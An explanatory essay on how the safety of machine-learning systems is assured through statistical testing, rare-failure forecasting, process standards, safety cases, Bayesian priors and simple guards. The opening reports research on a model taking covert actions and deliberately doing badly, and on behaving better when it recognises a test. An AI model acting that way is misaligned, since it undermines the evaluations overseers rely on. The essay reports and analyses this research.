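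In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published evidence that a model can behave better when it thinks it is being tested. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. In tests unlike those used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking part in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test, and more if it did not. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

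Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 30,000 tests, only 3,000 of them provide information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on the pfd rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit. Developers do not know the true percentage, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

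Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying recorded requests from real users, but this may fail as models get better at detecting small differences between tests and real use. Developers can also examine samples of real use after release. This avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it comes too late to support a decision to release. The problem is unlikely to matter for a pedestrian detector, since nothing in its training would reward it for behaving differently in a test.

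### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Several methods try to estimate the probability of a failure that ordinary testing would almost never produce. The oldest, importance sampling, draws more tests from difficult conditions and then corrects for the oversampling. If testers draw input x with probability q(x) instead of its operational probability Op(x), they weight each failure on x by Op(x)/q(x).

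Suppose one image in a million combines a wheelchair user, rain at night and a dazzling reflection, and the detector fails on 20% of these images. These failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pfd. Testers would need about 5 million ordinary test images, on average, to see one such failure. If they instead collect 1,000 of these scenes, they will see about 200 failures, and can multiply the 20% failure rate by one in a million to calculate the contribution to the pfd. However, they have to know how common the scenes are, and they learn nothing about failures in conditions they did not think to test.

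Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments most likely to cause a crash, then weighted the results. They also ran the method with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing, but its estimate can't be more realistic than its model of how other drivers behave.

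For language models, testers can use more information than whether each test passed. A model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so testers can work out that a prompt would produce a certain harmful answer once in a billion tries, without waiting to see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic calculated this probability, p, for each prompt in a test set. They then studied how the highest value grew with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that the share of prompts scoring above a high value s falls off exponentially if the score is defined as

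s = −ln(−ln p)

On a logarithmic scale, the highest scores then lie on a straight line, which the researchers extended to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a p of 10⁻⁹, and the line's slope is such that −ln p falls by a factor of ten when there are a thousand times as many prompts. The worst of a million prompts would then have a p of about 10⁻⁰·⁹, or 13%. The model would give a harmful answer soon after release, even though the test had found nothing alarming.

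The validation compared forecasts from small sets of prompts with results from sets up to a thousand times larger. The forecasts could predict when several harmful behaviours would appear, including help with dangerous chemicals. This is real evidence that the method works over a useful range. It does not show that the method would work for sets another thousand times larger, and the forecasts still depend on the prompts in use resembling those in the sample.

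In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) could check their estimates more directly because they used very small models, with at most four layers. They estimated how often random inputs from a simple distribution would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. By running about 4 billion inputs, they obtained nearly exact probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method enough computing power for only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, and all the methods they proposed did better than simply counting occurrences. Nobody can make the same check for a realistic failure of a large model, because finding the true probability would take too long.

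Butler and Finelli's objection to growth models also applies here. An experiment can show that a method is accurate only for failures common enough to count, so trusting it for rarer ones means assuming that the pattern continues. Extrapolation over a factor of a thousand now has some experimental support, so a developer might use it to look for risks that ordinary tests would miss. A low forecast is weaker evidence than a high one, because an unusual kind of prompt could depart from the extrapolated trend.

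### Do benchmarks need a causal theory?

A more basic objection is that test results for learned models have no bearing on future behaviour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI benchmarks with car crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can conclude that it would protect them at 30, because Newton's second law relates the force to the deceleration. They use that theory to choose the test speed. Researchers likewise choose patients for drug trials by weight because pharmacology gives them reason to think weight affects the dose. The paper argues that deep learning has no such theory. Nobody knows which features of an input a network relies on, so nobody can choose inputs that represent the rest.

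Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. An examiner writes a small set of safe and dangerous requests, and the toy sorts them all correctly. But every dangerous request in the set happens to contain the word "help", and the toy has learned to refuse any request containing that word. It would therefore answer a request for bomb-making instructions that didn't use the word. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

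The best reply is that random sampling can replace a causal theory. The proof of the 3/n rule does not depend on how the model works. Suppose 1% of the requests children really make are dangerous but do not contain "help". If the examiner drew 3,000 of children's requests at random, the sample would include about 30 of these, and the toy would fail on all of them. Medicine relies on the same principle when a trial shows that a drug works before anyone knows why. Lithium, for example, is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works.

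Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply and answer that developers keep changing their models until they pass, which fits the models to chance features of the benchmark. This is a serious problem in practice, but it has a statistical remedy. If a developer tries k versions on the same secret test set, learns only whether each one passed, and ships the first to pass without a failure, the 95% limit becomes ln(k/0.05)/n. For 100 versions this is 7.6/n, about two and a half times the limit for a single version. The remedy fails if the developer sees the questions or detailed scores, as is normal with public benchmarks.

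Their conclusion is therefore too strong for random held-out tests but fair for most benchmarks in use, whose makers write or select the questions instead of sampling them from real demands. It is also right about new conditions. The crash-test engineer can draw conclusions about untested speeds, but a random sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. Without a theory of what the network relies on, a developer cannot tell which changes in that distribution are harmless.

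Operating experience can provide some evidence about how a system will perform in a new place. Waymo's cars had between 65% and 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in each of five urban areas, which gives some reason to expect a good result in a similar sixth area. None of the five gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence about how the cars would perform in a snowy city.

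## What does evidence about the development process add?

When neither analysis nor testing can rule out dangerous faults, engineers also look at process evidence, which is evidence about how people built and checked the system. Some steps, such as writing requirements or labelling images, can introduce faults, and other steps are meant to catch them. If competent people carried out all these steps well, fewer faults should remain. Standards for conventional software such as DO-178C rely heavily on this reasoning, and regulators are now adapting it to machine learning.

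Suppose each person who labels street images overlooks 2% of the stop signs. If two people label every image and a third settles their disagreements, the only signs left unlabelled are those that both overlooked, which is 0.04% of all the signs if their mistakes are unrelated. A record of double labelling is therefore a reason to expect good labels. But if the instructions led both people to ignore signs partly hidden by branches, the second person would not catch the ones the first person missed. Evidence about the process should therefore include both a record that somebody performed a step and a reason to believe that the step works.

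### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a process called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its 18 activities, grouped into six stages. Each stage produces artefacts, such as documents, data sets, logs and test results, and ends with the developer filling in a template for one part of the safety case. The template supplies the claims, and the developer adds the details and the evidence.

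| Stage | Main claim | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the allocated requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model validly express the allocated ones | Requirements for the model; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how they were generated; validation results |
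| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies its requirements on data that its developers did not use | Verification results; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies the allocated requirements in the finished system | A log of deployment assumptions; an integration test plan and its results |

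Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. In **scoping**, the engineers start with the whole vehicle. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how far away the car must see a sign to stop comfortably. Based on these decisions, they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

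These limits depend on what the rest of the car does. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1% allows about 18 false stop signs a minute, so the car would be unusable if it braked for each one. If the braking software waited for three detections in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in nine hours. But successive frames look alike, so a detector that mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign in one frame will probably do so again in the next. The engineers would have to justify the 1% limit with evidence about the braking software and how errors cluster.

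In the **requirements** stage, the engineers translate the limits into quantities that can be measured on a model. In the example, they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes match the true ones. The engineers then have to show that a detector with this score also meets the three original limits, for instance by calculating real distances from the images. They also require the same score across four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

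At the **data** stage, the developer checks whether the images are relevant, accurate, balanced between classes and complete. They are complete if they cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones, so even 100 images of each could require 172,800 images. The car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the developer has to remove signs that British roads do not use. The labellers receive training, and somebody checks a random sample of their boxes. When the team sorts the images by condition, it finds too few with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

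For **learning**, the developer chooses YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and may start from weights trained for an autonomous truck. The team trains many candidates and tests them on internal data. Among those that meet the requirements, it selects the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms. The development log records these decisions and the reasons for them.

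**Verification** uses separate images, which people independent of the development team collect and manage. They deliberately include difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They also find the level of fog at which the score drops below 0.90 and compare it with the fog expected on the road. Because this set contains more hard cases than normal driving, it cannot by itself replace a random sample for estimating the probability of failure on demand.

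Finally, in **deployment**, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely. The team reruns the verification tests on that computer to check that the model still meets its requirements. After release, monitoring checks whether the detector's performance and operating conditions stay within the limits assumed during development.

Engineers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which people provide the correct answers for training. Paterson and colleagues did not design it primarily for large language models, and they leave open how to define precise safety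 metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

The word "sufficient" in several of the claims causes a further difficulty. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe a criticism by Klaes and colleagues that AMLAS breaks a claim of sufficiency into smaller claims that depend on each other. For example, whether 5,000 rainy images are enough depends on how well the trained detector works in rain, which depends partly on those images. An assessor therefore cannot settle the claim about the data before the claim about the model, and in practice probably has to use the verification tests to settle both.

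### Standards for road vehicles and aircraft

Standards bodies have begun to turn this kind of process into requirements. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Wolny and colleagues describe the safety case as the specification's key deliverable. ISO/PAS 8800 lists safety-related properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The developer has to propose and defend suitable limits for the particular vehicle, because "unreasonable risk" is not a number.

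Aviation has two closely related efforts. In one, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards, are jointly preparing a standard under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard adds assurance of the data and the training because nobody can trace a learned design to requirements as the existing standards expect.

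The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. Aviation engineers assign each function a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft does not allow machine learning at levels A or B. So if deploying an airliner's spoilers in flight would be catastrophic, a learned model could not control them under this standard, however well its developers documented their work.

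The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers derive the thresholds from the particular system's requirements, while the function's effect on safety determines which objectives and artefacts the developer needs. The presentation also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. These two descriptions are consistent if "correct" means that the aircraft's computer faithfully runs the model that passed its tests, since that model may still make an accepted number of errors.

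EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls similar work "learning assurance". In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The agency wants controls on how developers collect, select and label data, as well as evidence that the model performs its intended function, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances. The paper refers to "an appropriate level of performance" but doesn't specify one. It also describes MLEAP, a research project that looked for practical ways to assess generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

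| Framework | Status in October 2026 | Numbers | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | The developer has to justify limits for the vehicle | A safety case and its supporting evidence |
| EASA's learning assurance | Proposed rules and draft guidance | Performance appropriate to the intended function | Data selection, labelling, verification, monitoring and changes |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Thresholds derived from system requirements | Artefacts that depend on the function's safety effect |

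Work on the aviation documents has been slow. SAE's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments by April 2025, when the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

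Large language models are mostly outside these efforts so far. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or work with people, and EASA plans to add generative AI later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and operations that may have no human user present. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

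These frameworks reasonably do not set one failure rate for every model. Missing a stop sign in one frame out of 20 may be acceptable, while missing one tumour in 20 may not be. But two developers can then follow the same process and accept very different error rates, so an assessor has to examine the reasoning behind each threshold as well as the test result that meets it.

### Does a good process make software reliable?

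The main criticism of process evidence predates its use for machine learning. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target range for the probability of failure. For systems that act only rarely, level 3 means a probability of failure on demand between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The standard also recommends software development practices for each level. A developer who follows the level 3 practices might therefore claim to have achieved the level 3 failure probability.

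In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on whether such a claim was justified. They consider it reasonable to demand stricter practices for more critical software, but good practice does not guarantee that a system will be extremely reliable. They also found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. For example, nobody was systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

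Littlewood and Strigini had earlier summarised the approach of DO-178B, the aircraft software standard, as demanding a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody could demonstrate it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers thought this was a caricature. Others defended the standard, arguing that regulators had to rely on process because the failure probability was impossible to measure. Littlewood and Strigini reject that defence. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they want regulators to admit this and decide openly whether the risk is acceptable.

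In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson wants developers to provide direct evidence that the particular system has its critical properties, instead of arguing mainly that they followed approved practices. One reason is that the software industry had no records of failures comparable to those for cars. American authorities collect records of every fatal road accident, so researchers can relate deaths to design. One study found that the stiffness and height of pickup trucks made them more dangerous to other drivers. Another reason is that certified systems sometimes fail catastrophically, as a radiation therapy machine did in Panama in 2001 when it gave patients fatal overdoses.

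In 2000, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter studied 30 software products from one large firm and found that a more mature development process was associated with fewer defects. This supports the idea that process matters, but a defect count does not measure how often software fails, because some faults cause an error every day and others once in thousands of years. The study also covered conventional software, so it does not show how much a well-kept data log or a trained labelling team reduces the failures of a neural network.

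Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is also weak, and attribute this partly to the cost of running good experiments. They also examine European law on machinery and AI and find no argument for why meeting all its requirements would make a machine safe. A developer could comply fully and still have to show why the system is acceptable.

### Probability of perfection

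Littlewood and Strigini suggest that process evidence supports a claim about what they call the probability of perfection, rather than about a failure rate. This probability is the degree of belief that a system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. For the infusion pump that registered one key press as several, it could be how strongly an engineer believes that no sequence of key presses will ever cause this error again.

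Engineers use reviews and proof tools to find and remove faults, not to reach a particular failure rate such as one in 10,000 demands. If they remove every fault, the failure probability is zero, but a fault they miss could cause a failure every day or once in a century, and they cannot tell which from the quality of the review. Good practice can therefore strengthen an engineer's belief that no fault remains without supporting any particular failure rate above zero.

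The difference matters most for systems that run for a long time. Software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand has only about a 5% chance of handling 30,000 independent demands without failing. But if engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program is perfect, they can be at least 99% sure that it will handle any number of demands without failing. The remaining 1% is the chance that the program has some relevant fault, not the share of demands on which it fails, and such a fault may seldom cause a failure.

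This reasoning fits a short, carefully specified program much better than a trained model. Bensalem and colleagues object that a trained model's failures are so easy to find that perfection is not credible. For example, the stop-sign detector's safety requirement allows it to miss a sign in 5% of frames, so its developers do not attempt perfection in each frame.

The objection is convincing for the detector as a whole, but some parts of the system could still be perfect, and the system could still be free of some kinds of failure. The code that counts successive detections before braking could be perfect, and engineers might check it completely. A verifier can also prove a precise property of a small network, as with the aircraft collision avoidance networks. Bensalem and colleagues call for a design method that could keep a whole AI-based system free from serious failures even though the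 model inside it makes mistakes. But a large model that recognises signs in ordinary street scenes has neither a complete specification nor a record of rare failures, so good development practice gives almost no reason to think it is perfect.

### What the records are useful for

Even if process evidence cannot support a claim that a large model is perfect or an estimate of its failure rate, it can show whether a test result is trustworthy. The score alone cannot show that the tests were independent, realistic and held out from training. If the verification images came from the same drives as the training images, the detector might do well because it had already seen the same junctions. An assessor could discover the overlap from the data log.

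Development records also show how many models the developer tried. Each extra model tried on the same secret tests weakens the claim that a run without failures can support, and an assessor cannot learn the number of models from the final result alone. AMLAS addresses this by keeping the verification data separate and recording the development history, but the records help only if they are complete and truthful.

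A company's history can also affect what engineers reasonably expect before testing begins, and they can formally include this prior belief in the calculation. If a company has used the same process for ten similar detectors and all of them met their limits on the road, it has some reason to expect the eleventh to do so. Jackson accepts that companies can use their own records to predict defect rates within a family of products. But he warns that data about one product may not apply to another, or even to the same product in a different place. A new architecture, a new source of data or a new country would weaken the comparison, and a company building its first detector has no such history.

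The least disputed benefit is that a systematic process can expose omissions. In the stop-sign example, the developer noticed the shortage of heavy-rain images because the data requirements listed rain and somebody counted the images. Monitoring can reveal problems that the original list missed. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system, developed using AMLAS, that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This new hazard emerged during deployment and led the team to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

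A checklist may omit something its writers did not think of, but a written record gives other people a chance to notice the omission. For example, traffic signs mostly stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. The stop-sign detector's data requirements do not mention this difference. Removing the German signs that Britain does not use would not correct the problem, and testing on more German images would not reveal it. A reviewer who saw in the data log that the images came from Germany could ask whether the detector had learned to detect signs mainly on the right.

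## How are these kinds of evidence combined, and do the resulting arguments hold up?

The developer of a pedestrian detector may have a set of written requirements, a log of the training data, robustness proofs for some images and a record of 30,000 successful tests. None of these alone shows that the detector is acceptably safe, so the developer has to explain in the safety case how they support each other. Engineers can arrange the claims in a tree, use probability theory to combine test results with what they believed beforehand, or redesign the system so that it depends less on the model.

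### A claim tree for a learned component

Burton and Herd lay out such a tree in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. The top claim is that, on inputs that meet the stated assumptions, the model breaks its guarantee no more often than an agreed rate. To support it, the developer has to show that it found the model's likely shortcomings and their causes, and either reduced them or made the rest of the system compensate. Five narrower claims support this argument. Broken processors and ordinary programming faults need a separate argument.

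| Claim | What the developer has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements are complete and consistent, and the model's known limits are clear enough for the rest of the system to allow for them | Standard descriptions of the environment, conditions known to cause failures, safety analyses |
| Data | The training and test data are suitable, and their labels are accurate enough | Data requirements, coverage analysis, checks that test data are independent |
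| Design | This type of model can do the task, and other parts of the system limit the effect of its errors | Benchmarks on similar tasks, tests of monitors and plausibility checks |
| Performance | The model meets its requirements and has the properties they depend on, such as robustness | Tests, formal verification |
| Operation | The developer will detect and correct new problems after release | Monitoring, procedures for updating, restricting or withdrawing the system |

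A plausibility check is a typical design measure. If a pedestrian seems to move ten metres between two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, the car can treat at least one of the detections as an error. If the team still lacks sufficient evidence that the model performs well enough, it may have to renegotiate the requirement, for example by adding a radar so the car can tolerate more mistakes from the camera.

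To set the agreed failure rate, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with a target for the whole vehicle, such as being at least as safe as a human driver or a system without machine learning. Engineers then use a fault tree to work out how often each component may fail.

The argument also has to change after release. Experience on the road may confirm the developer's assumptions, which could justify lifting a restriction such as a ban on driving at night. If experience contradicts them, the developer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the argument is repaired.

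### Confidence in the context, the evidence and the reasoning

A tidy argument tree can hide weak points, so Burton and Herd adopt a method that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011. The writer marks each point that readers have to take on trust and attaches a separate confidence argument to it. The doubt may concern the context (whether the stated background is correct), the evidence (whether it is sound and relevant) or the inference (whether the claim follows from the evidence). Each confidence argument should include grounds for belief, the remaining gaps and the reasons those gaps are acceptable.

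One of their examples is an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that flags images unlike the training data so that the car can slow down. Suppose tests show that it flags 98% of unfamiliar images. The context is doubtful because defining unfamiliar images requires a full description of familiar ones, and there is no complete definition of a pedestrian. The evidence is doubtful because unfamiliar images are rare, so the 98% depends on which ones the testers happened to collect. The inference is doubtful because most of the pedestrians the car fails to detect may be in familiar images, in which case flagging unfamiliar ones would hardly change the failure rate.

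Burton and Herd use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to grade such doubts. Its two lower levels cover randomness and the width of confidence intervals, which more tests can reduce. The upper levels concern whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. The 98% could have a very narrow confidence interval and still leave severe doubt at the upper levels.

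Researchers have proposed several ways to combine these doubts into one number, but Burton and Herd point out that the results depend on confidence values that people must estimate by judgement. A rough calculation is still useful. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need to be 99% sure of each claim.

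Burton and Herd think a convincing argument is possible when the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, and may also be possible for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. They base this judgement on an analysis of how such arguments are structured, not on a survey of real ones. The practical advice that follows is to begin with restricted conditions and relax them as evidence accumulates.

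### Combining a prior belief with test results

Unlike the tree, Bayesian inference can show how much a good development process should reduce the number of tests, because it starts with a probability for each possible pfd and updates these probabilities after every test. But when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting distribution, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one.

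*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The engineers state only the part of their belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

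Suppose these engineers want to be 99% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and the model passes n tests without a failure. A clean run favours low pfds, so the least helpful place for the 90% is the top of its allowed range, at exactly 10⁻⁵. The other 10% does most damage just above 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but as hard as possible to disprove. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = 0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

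For the confidence to reach 99%, the term with 0.9 must become 99 times as large as the term with 0.1. It starts out 9 times as large, so the tests have to increase the ratio by a factor of 11. Each successful test multiplies the ratio by about e^(0.00009), and therefore

n ≈ ln 11 / 0.00009 ≈ 26,600

Without a prior belief, the calculation behind the 3/n rule requires about 46,000 tests for 99% confidence. The prior therefore reduces the number of tests by about 42%, though a weaker prior can increase it.

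| Confidence before testing that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ | Clean tests needed for 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75,500 |
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
| 99% | 0 |

The method saves tests only if the engineers start out more than about 61% confident. The last row also shows how much the number of tests depends on the prior, since engineers who start out 99% confident don't need to test at all.

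For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues compared the method with Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which required 275 million miles without a death. If engineers were 90% sure beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough for 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, but if the engineers were only 10% sure, the cars would need 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that a strong prior could make the required distance feasible to drive.

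The belief about 10⁻⁵ also limits what testing can show. No number of failure-free tests would support a claim that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, because nothing the engineers have said rules out a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵.

A single failure greatly weakens this kind of argument. Suppose the engineers also assume that no real system has a pfd below 10⁻¹⁵, the floor that Zhao and colleagues use for deaths per mile. After one failure, the worst distribution puts the 90% at that floor, where a failure is almost impossible, so the failure is very strong evidence that the system is in the bad 10%. To reach 99% confidence, the developer would need a total of about 277,000 tests with no second failure, compared with about 66,000 under the ordinary rule.

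Engineers can also misuse the method by taking the worst-case distribution for one question and using it to answer another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst case differs between questions, and that using the wrong one always errs towards optimism. After 1,000 clean tests, for instance, the distribution in the example above gives 91% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The distribution that maximises the expected pfd would give 96%, because it places the bad 10% at a pfd of about 10⁻³, which 1,000 clean tests can largely rule out.

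The basic method assumes independent tests under a fixed operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests that may influence each other and finds that consecutive failures increase the further testing needed. This matters when the tests are successive frames from a camera.

### What could justify the 90%?

The calculation is sound, so its value depends on the prior. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose a two-step argument in which evidence from development and verification supplies the prior, and operating data then strengthen it. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that existing methods can prove a learned system safe, and they also propose a two-step method, intended to give a statistical guarantee.

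Zhao and Banks's team give an example of how formal verification could supply the prior. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood around each of many labelled inputs. If these neighbourhoods cover all but a share ε of the inputs in use, and the network is right at the centre of each, then the pfd is at most ε. The engineers then estimate the probability that the verifier has a fault or that the correct answer changes somewhere inside a neighbourhood. If they estimate 10%, they have their 90% confidence in this bound.

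The argument works in the researchers' example, where the input is a single number. For images, the neighbourhoods that verifiers can handle are so small that a new street scene will almost never fall inside one. An ε of 10⁻⁵ would require all but one in 100,000 of the scenes a car meets to be nearly identical to images the developer had already checked. Dong and colleagues use a less demanding version that estimates the proportion of errors in each small region instead of proving there are none, then weights the regions by the operational profile. The result still depends on how well those regions and weights describe real inputs.

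A company's record might provide better support. If it has built eight similar detectors that all met a limit of 10⁻⁵, and it had no view beforehand about what share of its detectors would do so, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, that the next one will too. But the company would first have to show that each of the eight met the limit, which at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 demands without a failure per detector, or 2.4 million in all. The new detector would also have to be similar enough to the old ones for a fair comparison.

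For a large model with a new architecture, neither route is likely to support 90%. Zhao and colleagues call deriving such a figure rigorously an open challenge, and expect engineers to need expert judgement and past experience. They defend this by arguing that every safety case relies on judgements of confidence, whether or not anyone writes them down as numbers. That is true, but people are more likely to calculate with a judgement once it is written as a number. If an expert says 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, a developer who stops after 26,600 clean tests will calculate 99% confidence when only 92% is justified, and so understate the doubt by a factor of eight.

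The developer also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the experts said 90% partly because of good results on 10,000 images, those images cannot also count towards the 26,600.

### Guarding an untrusted model

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by adding a simple component that stops the model from causing harm. Suppose a learned model recommends how fast an infusion pump should deliver a drug. A guard written in a few lines of ordinary code compares each recommendation with a maximum rate that the pharmacist entered for the patient. If the recommendation is higher, the guard stops the pump and alerts a nurse. The safety claim is that the pump never exceeds the maximum.

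Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed designs of this kind in a 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They describe the model by its pfd, p, and the guard by the probability, q, that it is imperfect. If the guard is perfect, it catches every excessive rate and the system never fails in this way. If it is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails every time the model does, so the system fails with probability p. On average, therefore,

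system pfd ≤ p × q

If tests show that the model recommends an excessive rate at most once in 10,000 times, and the engineers are 99% sure that the guard is perfect, the limit for the system is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or one in a million. Showing this by testing the whole pump would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Testing the model alone to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and the rest of the confidence comes from the guard's code, which a person can read in a minute and a verifier can check completely.

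The formula holds even if the model and the guard fail on the same inputs, because whether the guard contains a fault is settled before the pump is switched on and does not depend on the input. The engineers can therefore multiply p by the probability of imperfection. They cannot, in general, multiply it by the guard's own pfd, because difficult inputs can defeat two components at once, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for redundant programs.

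The one-in-a-million figure is an average over two cases, and the engineers do not know which is true. There is a 99% chance that the pump never exceeds the maximum, and a 1% chance that it does so as often as once in 10,000 recommendations. A regulator who can't accept the second case should not accept the average either.

The engineers' doubts about the model and the guard must also be independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the hospital records drug concentrations in the wrong unit, which would cause errors in both the model and the guard. In the worst case, the system would then fail on every demand. This shared doubt alone adds 10⁻³ to the limit, making it about a thousand times higher than the product. For a well-built guard, such mistakes in the requirements are likely to matter more than mistakes in the code.

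The guard must also check every recommendation and have a safe action available. Stopping the pump is safe only if the patient can do without the drug until a nurse arrives. If the guard wrongly rejects one recommendation in a thousand and the model makes one a minute, the pump will stop about every 17 hours. Even a perfect guard enforces only the rule it contains, and a rate below the maximum can still be wrong for the patient, so the developer needs other evidence about those errors.

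This design also helps when the model changes often. The developer has to test the model again after each retraining, but the case for the guard still holds because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

### The case for trusting the model as little as possible

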